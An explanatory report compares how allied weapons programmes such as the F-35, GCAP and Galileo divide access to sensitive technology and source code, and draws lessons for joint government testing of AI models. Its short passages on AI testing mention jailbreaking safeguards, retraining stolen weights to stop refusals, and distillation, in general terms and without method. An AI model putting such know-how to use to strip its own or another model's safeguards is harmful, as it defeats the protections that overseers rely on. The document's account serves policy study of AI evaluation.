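# How allied co-development programmes share sensitive technology, and what that implies for joint AI safety testing

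## What allied co-development is and what joint AI testing would share

Allied co-development is the joint design of a weapon or other sensitive system by several friendly states, which split the cost and the work and each take a share of the result. In joint AI safety testing, government bodies from two or more countries examine the same AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, preferably before its developer releases it. Both practices require the holder of a technology to give foreigners access it would rather withhold, and both leave those foreigners relying on technology they do not fully control. Weapons partners have been negotiating over access and control for more than half a century, whereas governments began testing AI models together only in 2024.

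### Buying, licensing, sharing intelligence and developing together

Countries usually acquire foreign military technology by buying it. For example, Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* lists Belgium and Poland as customers for the American fighter under Foreign Military Sales, the channel through which the US government sells arms to other governments. According to DSCU's *Systems Acquisition and International Armaments Cooperation* (2024), a chapter from the Pentagon's textbook on arms sales, the United States will generally sell a major system this way only after it has passed operational testing and been approved for full-rate production. These buyers therefore join when little of the design work remains.

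Under licensed production, a country builds another country's design in its own factories. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes about 30 PAC-3 air defence missiles a year in Japan under licence from Lockheed Martin and could make about 60, according to a Reuters story carried by FBC News, *US-Japan Patriot missile production plan hits Boeing component roadblock* (2024). The obstacle to making more was a shortage of one component, which Boeing makes in the United States, so Japan still depended on a US supplier despite having its own production line.

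Allies that share intelligence pass on their findings but keep the systems that produced them. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exchange intercepted communications under arrangements that grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States. A country that receives a report often doesn't learn how its ally obtained the information.

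Co-development differs from all of these because the partners take part while the design is still open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, contrasts it with a buyer-seller relationship: participants typically contribute money, staff, facilities or information and receive a share of what the project produces. The United States and Australia have developed the Mark 48 torpedo together since 2003. Under the agreement that ran from 2009 to 2019, they split an estimated $407 million in the ratio 85:15. Cost shares are easier to write down than the two other matters that DSCU says partners must settle, which are who does which work and what rights each will have to use the results. A cost ratio also does not show how much of a torpedo's software the junior partner's engineers may read.

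Most of the experience that AI testers might draw on comes from four programmes. One is the F-35, a stealth strike fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Britain joined the programme in 1995, and seven more countries followed after full development began in 2001, in tiers based on how much each paid. By December 2024, 19 governments had agreed to buy the jet, including seven allies that share its development cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

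Britain, Italy and Japan have been developing a fighter together since December 2022 through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and want it in service by 2035. In December 2023 they signed a treaty creating a joint organisation to run the programme (BAE Systems, *National industry leaders welcome Italy, Japan and UK Government agreement*, 2023). Canada became the first observer in July 2026, a status that involves no financial commitment (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet*, 2026).

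AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first "pillar" is meant to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers joint work in eight other areas, including artificial intelligence.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Its centrifuges make fuel for power stations but could also make material for bombs, so the partners had to run a business together while guarding the centrifuge design.

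### What a frontier model is, and who tests it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored as computer files, and whoever copies them has the model. A competitor would also need the training code and the methods around it to build the next model rather than only run this one. The training data include text, images, code, worked problems and people's ratings of earlier answers. Together, the weights, training code and training data correspond to what weapons engineers would recognise as source data, the information needed to understand and change a system. For an aircraft, that means source code, design files and test results.

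Safeguards are harder to place because only some are in the weights, where developers have trained the model to decline certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs, or staff and software that watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without these separate safeguards and try to train away the rest.

Most frontier models belong to US companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no allied government commissioned the leading ones. Governments commission fighter jets themselves, so they can write their terms into the contract. Britain, Italy and Japan could do this when they placed the £4.6 billion GCAP development contract described in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). A government that wants to test a leading AI model has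 to ask a private firm, which answers to US law and to the wishes of the US government.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and note that several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on developers' goodwill. The White House interrupted that access for 17 days in autumn 2026.

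UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, when the Trump administration refocused it on national security and assessing foreign models. It also got early access to models through voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Unlike UK AISI, CAISI belongs to the government that regulates those companies and buys from them.

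The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings such bodies together. It began in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Britain as coordinator for 2026. This membership does not match that of any military alliance, so terms that would satisfy the three AUKUS governments might not satisfy all ten members.

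A safety test starts with a decision about what to look for, such as whether a model could help an amateur break into a power company's computers. Some testers first write a "risk model", an account of how this ability could lead to real harm. They then set tasks that resemble steps in such an attack and try to get the model's best performance by rewording instructions, supplying software tools and allowing many attempts. Evaluators call this elicitation, and without it a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's ability. They also read the transcripts, since a model can fail a task because a tool broke. A separate group may attack the safeguards by looking for wording that gets a forbidden answer (a "jailbreak"). Network members agree on much of this procedure, and that a report should describe its methods and uncertainties well enough for others to repeat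 the work.

Most of these steps need only query access, meaning permission to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Others need more access, and testers may want to use a version with the outer filters off, inspect the numbers inside the model as it works, or retrain it.

### What a joint test could expose

A model's weights are the most valuable asset involved, and in an ordinary test they are among the easiest to protect. With query access, the tester sends questions to the developer's computers, and the weights stay there. Protecting the weights is harder when testers want to know whether an attacker could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing requests. Someone has to try the retraining, which means either giving the tester the weights or letting the tester work inside the developer's systems.

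The developer's methods can also leak, though more slowly. A tester may see the model's written reasoning, the instructions the company places before each conversation, or the rules a filter uses to block requests, and any of these can reveal how the product works. A competitor with enough of the model's outputs can also train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation.

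Testers also have secrets to protect. When they send test questions to a developer's computers, the company can record them. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may answer them from memory, and its score will mean little. Some questions are sensitive even without their answers. A well-made question about nuclear weapons, for example, can reveal what its author knows. A government therefore has reason to be wary of foreign companies, and of foreign governments that might read the companies' records.

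The last kind of information is the weaknesses that a test finds. A working jailbreak helps the developer fix the safeguard, but until the fix arrives it is equally useful to anyone who wants dangerous help. If a model discovers unknown flaws in widely used software during a cyber test, anyone with the transcript could exploit them. The AI Security Institute says Network members and companies have not settled what information to share, because openness about methods conflicts with the need to stop others from reproducing a dangerous capability. Each government that joins a test makes this harder by adding staff and computers from which the record could leak.

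Weapons partners manage such exposure partly through export law, and three of its terms matter here. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign recipient. A third-party transfer occurs when a partner passes technology it has received to someone outside the original agreement, which usually requires the supplier's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States, which American rules treat as an export to that person's country.

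The United States has two main sets of such rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military items and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for civilian items with military uses. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, explains that nationality under the EAR is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while under the ITAR it includes every country where the person is or has ever been a citizen, or is now a permanent resident. A spoken briefing can count as a release of technology. Participants' nationalities could therefore matter in a joint test of controlled technology even if no files left the building.

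### Two dangers and four rights

Sharing too much risks a leak. A thief who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it, whereas building a fighter from stolen plans still takes factories, materials and years of practice. A stolen copy of the weights also can't be recalled. Sharing too little creates a problem that is easier to miss. It gives one partner unilateral control, meaning the power to use, alter, withhold or switch off the shared system without the others' agreement, and the others have to take that partner's word for what the system does.

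Tighter controls on sensitive technology tend to make it harder for allies to take part in a joint programme, while faster sharing tends to weaken protection. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), an early audit of the F-35 programme, warned that giving allies an aircraft close to the American version would "push the boundaries of U.S. disclosure policy", and that pressure to approve export authorisations on schedule could lead to inadequate reviews. It also warned that slow authorisations could keep the partners' firms from bidding for the work the partners had joined to win. The GCAP governments adopted a compromise in Article 5 of their treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the “Global Combat Air Programme”* (text from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). They must support transfers among themselves "to the maximum extent possible", but subject to their laws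 and with due consideration of national security, so the strength of the commitment depends on who decides what national security requires.

"Control" can be divided into separate rights, and a partner can hold one without the rest. Access usually means the right to see or use a system, but a partner may be allowed to use a system without seeing how it works. For example, a sealed unit is a component that a partner may use but not open or study. A tester with query access to a model is in much the same position.

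The right to change a system is rarer. In a weapons programme, it belongs to the design authority, the body that may approve modifications and certify them as safe. An air force that owns its jets but lacks this authority may have to wait for another country's engineers before it can fit its own missile. Operational sovereignty, a state's ability to use, maintain and upgrade a system without another state's permission or help, depends heavily on this right and on the source data needed to exercise it. Only the developer of a closed AI model can retrain it or rewrite its safeguards, so an ally that finds a fault can only report it and rely on the developer to fix it.

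The GCAP partners acknowledge in their treaty's preamble that exports matter to the programme's economic and political success, so a partner that can veto transfers to third parties can block part of what the others joined for. In AI testing, partners will more often pass on a finding than a system. If UK AISI discovers a jailbreak in an American model, someone has to decide whether it may tell its counterpart in Tokyo.

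The right to cut off other participants gets the least attention while relations are good. Turkey was a paying partner in the F-35 programme until its expulsion in 2019. An air force that has already received its aircraft keeps them after a dispute, even if it later loses access to spare parts and software updates. But a tester who depends on query access must stop testing as soon as the developer closes the account.

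## Partner levels: who was given access, and how it was withdrawn

Tiered access means that partners in the same programme have different rights to see information and influence decisions, usually depending on how much each contributes. It is separate from workshare, which determines whose companies get the contracts. A country can win a lot of work making parts to someone else's drawings and still learn little about the aircraft as a whole. Access to information also doesn't guarantee influence, since a partner's engineers may read most of a programme's files while their government has no say in later design decisions.

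The F-35 programme is a good case for studying these differences because the United States offered its allies separate terms for information, influence and the chance to compete for work. Turkey later lost all three at once.

### What each level bought

The United States offered three levels of partnership in the F-35's development phase, and only Britain took Level I. The Pentagon wanted Britain to take a 10 per cent share, about $2.5 billion, a figure sometimes given as Britain's actual contribution. According to GAO's 2003 audit, Britain lacked the money for that share and agreed to pay $2.056 billion. US negotiators accepted the lower sum in exchange for concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on sales and transfers to third parties. They then lowered the other partners' targets in proportion.

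GAO took the following terms from the partners' memoranda of understanding, the agreements between defence ministries that govern each phase of the programme.

| Partner | Level | Agreed contribution | Posts in the programme office | Permitted use of programme data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | I | $2,056 million | 10 | Any version of the F-35 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 5 | Conventional and short take-off versions |
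| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 3 | Conventional version and the F-16 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 1 | The development project |
| Australia, Canada | III | $150 million each | 1 each | The development project |
| Denmark, Norway | III | $125 million each | 1 each | The development project |

Some of these sums included contributions in kind. Denmark, for instance, counted $15 million for the use of an F-16 in flight tests and of NATO command equipment in a study. The partners contributed about $4.5 billion in cash, or 14 per cent of development costs.

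Britain's payment let its officials help set the aircraft's requirements and trade performance against cost, which is how British military needs entered the F-35's requirements document. They also took part in the final choice of contractor. Britain's senior representative in the programme office reported to the head of the programme, whereas the Italian and Dutch representatives reported to the programme's international director. A Level III country had no direct vote on requirements, and its single officer both represented the nation and sat on the team for command, communications and intelligence systems.

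Partners also differed in how they could use the data they were allowed to read. Britain could use programme data for its own later work on any version of the aircraft, including design and manufacture. A Level III partner could use it only for its work on the development project, so a Norwegian officer could read a document in the programme office that Norway had no permission to use for its own work at home.

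All partners would receive their aircraft before later Foreign Military Sales customers, in an order that depended on their contributions, and would get a share of any levy on sales to non-partners. The United States also excused Level I and II partners from the charge that foreign buyers normally pay towards past research and development, but promised Level III partners only that it would consider doing so. Israel and Singapore paid about $50 million each for a status below partnership, which gave them programme updates and studies of their own requirements but no staff in the programme office.

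Partners' contributions were fixed in advance, so none had to cover any of the increase when the estimated cost of the development phase rose from $21.2 billion in 1996 to $33.1 billion by 2003. GAO warned that further growth might fall almost entirely on the United States. This arrangement was good for the allies, but American decisions to delay production or cut quantities could still raise the price of the jets they planned to buy.

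Pentagon officials required F-35 contractors to choose suppliers by competition as far as was practical, so a country's contribution did not entitle its firms to contracts. Other joint programmes had guaranteed firms work in proportion to what their government paid, and the officials blamed that practice for cost and schedule problems in projects such as the Medium Extended Air Defense System, a missile defence programme. Partner governments broadly accepted competition, but some told GAO's auditors that political support at home would depend largely on winning contracts worth at least about as much as they had paid in. Most partners had also secured a clause that let them leave the development phase if their industry got too little work.

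Lockheed Martin responded by signing agreements with some governments and suppliers about the work they could bid for. In at least one case, it promised a foreign contractor enough work to provide a major part of the return its country expected. These private agreements preserved the quota in some cases. Pentagon officials conceded that the agreements departed from open competition and said they hoped the practice would not spread.

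### Disclosure limits inside the joint office

Once partner staff had started work, their country's level had less effect on what they could read. In the programme's early concept phase, they had received data only on their own country's projects, through a paper release process that needed senior approval. By 2003, staff from countries at every level had equal access to most of the programme's unclassified database.

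The remaining limits depended on nationality and assignment. Some files were open only to Americans, and others only to members of the team concerned. A foreign officer could ask another team for its documents if US rules allowed their release to that officer's country. Lockheed Martin kept a separate database of contractor information. Existing export agreements and the National Disclosure Policy (the US rules for releasing military information to other governments) restricted what partners could see in it. A country's level still affected access indirectly, because ten people spread over several teams would see more information than one person on a single team.

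A later joint body, the F-35 operational test team, worked under more detailed rules. Manufacturers run technical tests to check that an aircraft functions, and the armed forces run operational tests to find out whether it can do the job they bought it for. Some partners stayed out of the team because joining meant buying at least one test aircraft, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*. The Netherlands bought two and received them in 2013, but had to pay to store them because testing did not begin until 2015.

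The U.S. Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014) reproduces the agreement that the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia made for these tests. An American disclosure officer had to clear the job description of every foreign member of the team. Foreign staff could not hold command or any post that US law reserves for American officials. They could see only the classified information that their work required, during normal duty hours, and needed approval to keep it in their personal custody. They could not act as liaison officers, and could pass restricted information between the two governments only if the project's security instructions allowed it. Any classified information they saw still counted as information supplied to their own government, which then had a duty to protect it.

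Voting rights in the test programme were only loosely related to financial contributions. Britain's share of the $550.87 million cost ceiling was $44.97 million and the Dutch share was $37.5 million, and each country supplied two aircraft. Britain had one of the three votes on the executive committee, and the United States had the other two. The Netherlands sent a delegate who could not vote, as did Australia, which paid $19 million and supplied no aircraft. Every member had a say in approving the financial procedures and the parts of the management plan that affected it.

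The United States promised to share its test report with partners only as far as disclosure laws allowed, although partners were free to write their own. A partner could therefore help pay for a test and fly in it, but still receive only an edited version of the American report.

Even Britain, which was pressing for access to the aircraft's source code, had no exemption from US controls. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) reports the views of 16 people from British industry and government. Most saw the need to protect sensitive technology, but they complained of unnecessary limits on sharing information and of waiting six to nine months for decisions from Washington. After a fire at a supplier's plant, one firm chose to wait for the plant to be rebuilt rather than seek US approval for another supplier.

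The survey scores are milder than such stories suggest. Respondents rated the statement that US requirements caused major delays on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Industry representatives averaged 6.0 and officials 5.3. Interviewees also said they often could not separate the effects of export rules from the ordinary difficulty of working with American firms on a complex military project.

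### Turkey's removal from the F-35

The three levels applied only to the development phase. *The F-35 Dispute and Tensions in the U.S.-Turkey Relationship* (Taylor, 2019) explains that Turkey was an equal member under the 2006 production agreement. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) lists the Turkish ministry with the other eight members in a decision on how many aircraft each country planned to buy. By 2019 Turkey had invested more than $1 billion and intended to buy 100 jets. Seven Turkish companies made more than 800 of the aircraft's components, including parts of the airframe, landing gear, engine and wiring.

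Turkey had also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system designed to find and destroy aircraft like the F-35, after growing tired of waiting for a Western one. The Pentagon feared that if Turkey operated the S-400 and the F-35 in the same area, Russia could get detailed data on how the jet appears on radar. In February 2019 Congress blocked spending on F-35 deliveries to Turkey until it received a report on the purchase, and on 1 April the Pentagon suspended the delivery of two jets. The first S-400 parts arrived in July. Within days, the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

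The legal basis for withholding aircraft was much firmer than the basis for removing a partner. Taylor points out that the production agreement let each member halt transfers under its own national law. The United States was also the first owner of every F-35, and its Arms Export Control Act gave both the State Department and Congress ways to refuse an export. But the agreement had no procedure for expelling a member, only for voluntary withdrawal or termination by mutual consent.

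The 2014 test agreement, which Turkey never joined, has the same gap. Its members must also settle disputes by consultation alone, without going to any court or tribunal.

The other partners eventually worked around the gap by replacing the agreement. In April 2021 the United States formally notified Turkey of its removal, after terminating the 2006 memorandum and signing a new one with the remaining partners, according to a Pentagon official cited in Duvar English's *US officially notifies Turkey of removal from F-35 program*. A right that depends on membership of an agreement offers little protection if the other members can make a new agreement among themselves.

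Removing Turkey from the programme was easier than replacing its factories. Before the removal, Taylor cited an estimate that losing the factories would delay 50 to 75 aircraft by 18 to 24 months. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, put the one-off cost of moving the work at $500 million to $600 million. In remarks carried by The Express Tribune, she said Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in projected work over the programme's life. Lord planned to wind down Turkish production by March 2020, but the Pentagon later let firms complete existing contracts, which kept some parts coming until 2022. Making components therefore kept Turkish industry involved for longer but did not prevent Turkey's removal.

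The way the programme awarded work may have made Turkey easier to replace. GAO reported in 2003 that countries with less developed aerospace industries were likely to get contracts as second suppliers, or for "build-to-print" work, in which a firm makes a part from another company's drawings. A customer that holds the drawings can take them to another factory. A partner is harder to replace if it designs an essential component and keeps the knowledge of how to make it.

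The main argument for removing Turkey is that all F-35 operators depend on the same secret stealth technology, so a leak through Turkey could have endangered British or Norwegian pilots as well as American ones. The White House called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence-collection platform" and said the F-35 could not coexist with it. Washington had also given Turkey ample warning. Partners had staff in the programme office with access to its files, so it would have been awkward to refuse Turkey the aircraft while continuing to show it how the design was developing.

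Turkey's foreign ministry called the decision unfair, unilateral and without legal grounds. According to the Yetkin Report, it also complained that the United States had not responded to a proposal to examine the risk together with NATO. Taylor confirms that Washington rejected proposals for further technical study. He also warned that this heavy-handed treatment could damage the credibility of future joint projects and make purely European ones more attractive, even to American allies that had no quarrel with Washington.

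On this evidence, refusing to deliver the jets was justified. Turkey's first aircraft were not due to arrive until November 2019, so the United States could prevent the feared exposure before it began. Removing the Turkish suppliers is harder to defend on security grounds. A factory that makes landing gear parts does not give Russia a radar picture of the aircraft, and the Pentagon kept accepting Turkish parts for about three years. Removing the suppliers worked mainly as a penalty and a warning to any other partner considering Russian equipment.

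Turkey's exclusion may not be permanent, although American law now blocks its return. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Turkey could not rejoin while it kept its Russian S-400 system, citing the annual defence authorisation act and a 2017 sanctions law (Brody, *Still a Flight Risk*, 2026). In July President Trump said he would lift the US sanctions imposed in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, 2026). JINSA (2026), a think tank that opposes Turkey's return, replied that he could begin lifting sanctions on his own authority but could not lawfully hand over the jets while the S-400 remained on Turkish soil.

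On 1 December 2026 Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and that the United States would supply the F-35. *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Trump could decide once the S-400s had gone to another country. The Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, asked for the original 100 aircraft on the original terms. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) describes the announcement as a possible return to the programme, but a sale alone would not restore Turkey's partner status or its factories' contracts.

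Opponents in Congress want Turkey to do more than remove the Russian system. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a letter in which 18 members also object to Turkey's policies towards Greece, Cyprus and Israel. If those objections prevail, Turkey will have to meet conditions that were not part of the stated reason for its removal from the programme.

### Britain and Galileo's encrypted service

Britain lost its place in the secure part of Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, although no one had accused it of endangering the system. Anyone with a suitable phone can use Galileo's open signal, but the system also has an encrypted signal for governments, called the Public Regulated Service. This signal is harder to jam or imitate and is intended for users such as armed forces and emergency services.

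The British government estimated that Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo as an EU member. Surrey Satellite Technology, a British company, built the navigation payloads for most of the first-generation satellites, and other British firms worked on the security of the encrypted service.

EU rules adopted in 2011, when Britain was still a member, allow a non-member country to use the encrypted service only after it signs agreements on security and access. Even then, its companies may not make the security modules, the receiver components that handle encryption. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission said these rules would apply to Britain as they do to any other non-member, and in 2018 British firms began to lose the chance to win sensitive contracts.

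Britain could still have negotiated to use Galileo's encrypted signal, which British companies had helped to develop, but it also wanted to keep its part in the system's design and security. Its government argued that British forces could not depend on a signal whose workings it could not check. When the EU refused, Prime Minister Theresa May announced in late 2018 that British forces would not rely on Galileo.

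The EU had reasons to refuse Britain an exemption. Outside the Union, Britain would no longer be subject to EU security rules or the EU's court, and an exemption would have encouraged other non-members to ask for the same. The EU had also built Galileo partly to avoid depending on an outside power for navigation.

Britain replied that it remained a close military ally, and that exclusion would not erase what its engineers already knew. It also warned in 2018 that shutting out its industry could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the EU up to €1 billion more. The security case for excluding Britain was weaker than the case against delivering F-35s to Turkey, since no one could identify a comparable way for secrets to reach an adversary. The legal case was stronger, because the EU was applying an existing rule.

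Britain's contribution did not give it enough leverage to change that rule. The EU ordered its next generation of satellites from Airbus in Germany and Thales Alenia Space in Italy. Britain set aside £92 million to plan its own navigation system, then abandoned that design in 2020.

Past payments protected neither country, because the programmes had already spent the money and could find other suppliers for the work. Britain could have read the terms for outsiders before it voted to leave, but Turkey had no agreed text setting out what conduct could get a partner removed or what would then happen to its investment. The 2014 F-35 test agreement covers part of this for countries that leave by choice. They keep the information they have already received and must still protect it.

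## Who controls the source code and design data

Control of source code and design data determines what a partner can do with a system after delivery. Air forces fly a fighter for decades, during which they want to fit new weapons, correct faults and prepare the aircraft for new enemy radars. Most of that work now involves software. Engineers write software as source code, which a trained person can read, and then convert it into a form the computer can run. A country that buys a jet normally gets only the converted form. It can run the software, but its engineers will struggle to work out how it behaves or to alter it safely.

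### Owning, reading, changing and certifying

Disputes over source code and design data involve four rights that people often confuse: owning the data, reading it, changing it and certifying the change. The owner, often a company rather than a government, decides who else may use the data and on what terms. Permission to read it lets a partner's engineers trace the cause of a failure, though they may have no right to change it. A partner with the right to change the code still can't put its version into service until the design authority accepts it as safe. An ally allowed to inspect an AI model's weights would likewise need separate permission to retrain the model.

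Fitting a new missile to a jet usually requires more than one of these rights. The aircraft's computers have to pass the target's position to the missile, the cockpit display has to show when the weapon is ready, and the flight controls have to adjust for the sudden loss of weight at launch. Someone has to read the existing code, write the additions and run the trials, and an official has to sign the clearance that lets pilots fire the weapon.

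A partner's rights also depend on where the data came from. Cooperation agreements commonly separate "background" information, which a government or company had before the project or developed outside it, from "foreground" information, which the project creates. Partners usually get broad rights to the foreground because they all paid for it. The background still belongs to whoever brought it, and the others may normally use it only as far as the project requires. The two are hard to separate in a finished aircraft. If a jointly developed radar function runs on a company's older software, the right to change the function is of little use to a partner that can't see that software.

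Partners can also bargain with the background they bring to a programme. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Britain gained senior status in the F-35's development partly because it offered expertise and intellectual property that no other foreign partner could, and partly because it planned to buy the most aircraft (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

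### Britain's dispute over the F-35 code

That status did not settle whether Britain could alter the F-35's software. James Arbuthnot, minister for defence procurement in 1996, told Moore and colleagues that he had believed even then that Britain should leave the project unless it was guaranteed access to critical items such as source code.

According to *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), ministers took up the issue in 2004, when Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon wrote to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee said Britain needed to be able to maintain and upgrade the jet independently. It wanted assurances of this before the programme was too far advanced, and questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without them. A British official later told Moore and colleagues that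 Lord Drayson, then the procurement minister, had been prepared to pull out.

In its 2005 industrial strategy, the Ministry of Defence argued that Britain had to be able to adapt the equipment it bought as its needs changed, though it accepted that the United States had technology to protect. The ministry insisted that it was not seeking a commercial advantage for British firms. It also complained that American disclosure policy suited joint projects less well than the policies of Britain's European partners.

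In May 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 while preserving its operational sovereignty. Officials argued over the details for the rest of the year. In December the Commons committee told the government to prepare a "plan B", meaning another aircraft, if it did not have the necessary assurance by the end of the month. Britain accepted the American assurances that month and joined the production phase.

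Bush and Blair had said what Britain would be able to do with the aircraft but had not promised it the source code. This mattered in late 2009, when the head of international affairs at the F-35 programme office said that the United States would not release the code to any partner, and "that includes everybody". Staff at a reprogramming facility would instead develop the software, integrate changes and send new versions to every operator. The Ministry of Defence avoided a public quarrel, replying that Britain had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving whatever it would need for operational sovereignty.

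The Americans had reason to worry about leaks. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that unauthorised access at BAE Systems, the largest British contractor, might have compromised advanced F-35 technology. Moore, Young and colleagues point out that the inspector general mainly criticised the Pentagon, whose security service had not done enough to collect and analyse BAE's audit reports. There is also an engineering argument for keeping one version of the software. If a dozen air forces each altered the code, Lockheed Martin would have to test every upgrade against a dozen variants, and the jets might no longer exchange information reliably.

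In the 2011 interviews by Moore and colleagues, British views on access to source code varied with the work people did. One company was getting the code it needed, though not all it wanted. Another had assumed when planning its work that it would get none, and used complicated workarounds or left the job to American firms. Staff at a third had never been given access to the software, and their representative expected that British firms would not fully understand what a system was doing when it failed. One official noted that some access agreements were in writing, but doubted that Britain would get everything it needed and thought the government should have an exit strategy.

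Several interviewees expected trouble over Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that Britain wanted to carry on the F-35. Its maker, MBDA, would need American software to integrate it. One official predicted that the Americans would refuse to share that software and would ask for Meteor's instead, to do the integration themselves. Britain would then have had to release source data for a European missile to use it on a jet it had helped pay for. With the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain built with Germany, Italy and Spain, the British government had access to the code and could integrate equipment quickly and on its own.

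Meteor has since flown on the F-35, but Britain still depends on American priorities for new weapons. Sophy Antrobus, a former Royal Air Force officer at King's College London, told the Lords committee that Britain had weakened its position by not committing to the 138 jets it once planned. It had bought 48 and intended to buy another 27. Bronk said that Australia, which has 72 F-35s and flies them almost twice as much, competes with Britain to have its preferred weapons integrated first. He added that the United States has more use for the weapons Australia wants.

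Britain has some influence over these decisions. It had 38 people in a programme office of about 2,000 at the last count Antrobus had seen, and it votes directly after the three American services on the steering groups. It also runs its own operational tests on the aircraft it receives. This influence is useful, but it falls short of the independent upgrades the Commons committee called for in 2005.

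### Mission data and the shared laboratory

Britain has more freedom to change the data that the F-35's software uses than to change the software itself. A mission data file contains the information the jet needs to recognise and respond to radars, missiles and other aircraft. Engineers can revise this file without rewriting the software.

The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence staff gather information on the radars and weapons that the jet may meet, including the signals they give off.
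2. Engineers in a reprogramming laboratory turn this information into a file that the aircraft's computers can compare with what its sensors detect.
3. They test the file in the laboratory against simulated signals and correct any wrong identifications.
4. Before a flight, ground crews load the file and the mission plan through the aircraft's logistics network. The plan includes a route chosen to suit the jet's stealth and the enemy's air defences.
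5. After landing, crews download what the sensors recorded, and analysts use it to improve the next file.

ODIN is gradually replacing ALIS, the current logistics network. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, describe the mission data package as one of the jet's most potent weapons, because a pilot without it is easier to detect and shoot down. An air force therefore needs to update this data quickly when an enemy changes its radars.

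According to Bronk's evidence to the International Relations and Defence Committee, Britain and Australia can modify and create their own mission data and electronic warfare files to a significantly greater extent than other partners can. They do this work at ACURL, a laboratory in the United States. Italy, the Netherlands and Norway have a separate laboratory and relatively good access to the software, but not as much. Only the United States has more access than Britain and Australia.

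US policy restricts where the allies may use this freedom. Trevithick and Rogoway quote a US Air Force page about the complex that programs and tests mission data for foreign operators. The countries it supports, including Britain and Australia, pay the whole cost of the work, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. British staff can therefore write a file to meet a British need, but they must do so in the United States. In the 2011 interviews, one industry representative had already warned that a British facility there would be expensive and would probably have no role for British companies.

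The arrangement also exposes the allies' own secrets. A mission data file reflects what a country knows about its enemies, and flight recordings show where its jets went and what they found. Several operators have paid for firewalls to keep some of this information from passing through the shared network to the United States. These junior partners are protecting their data from the senior partner, although allies tend to discuss leaks as something that junior partners might cause.

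### Could the United States switch the jets off?

In March 2025 the Trump administration cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers began asking whether the United States could also disable allied F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that it could. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin repeated both denials. The UK Defence Journal reported a similar assurance from Defence Minister Luke Pollard, who said British forces could operate the jet "at a time and place of our choosing".

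No public evidence contradicts these denials, and there is good reason to believe them. Bronk told the Lords committee that a built-in switch would be an enormous weakness in America's own aircraft, because an enemy who discovered it could ground them too.

Trevithick and Rogoway argue that the United States would not need such a switch, because ending support would have much the same effect. Lockheed Martin, and to a lesser extent the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, kept key rights to the data needed for maintenance. Many electronic components are sealed units that operators have to return to designated facilities, and their own technicians do not know how to repair them. Spare parts are scarce even for the US Air Force. An operator without support could take parts from some jets to keep others flying, but its mission data would go out of date and its stealth coatings would deteriorate.

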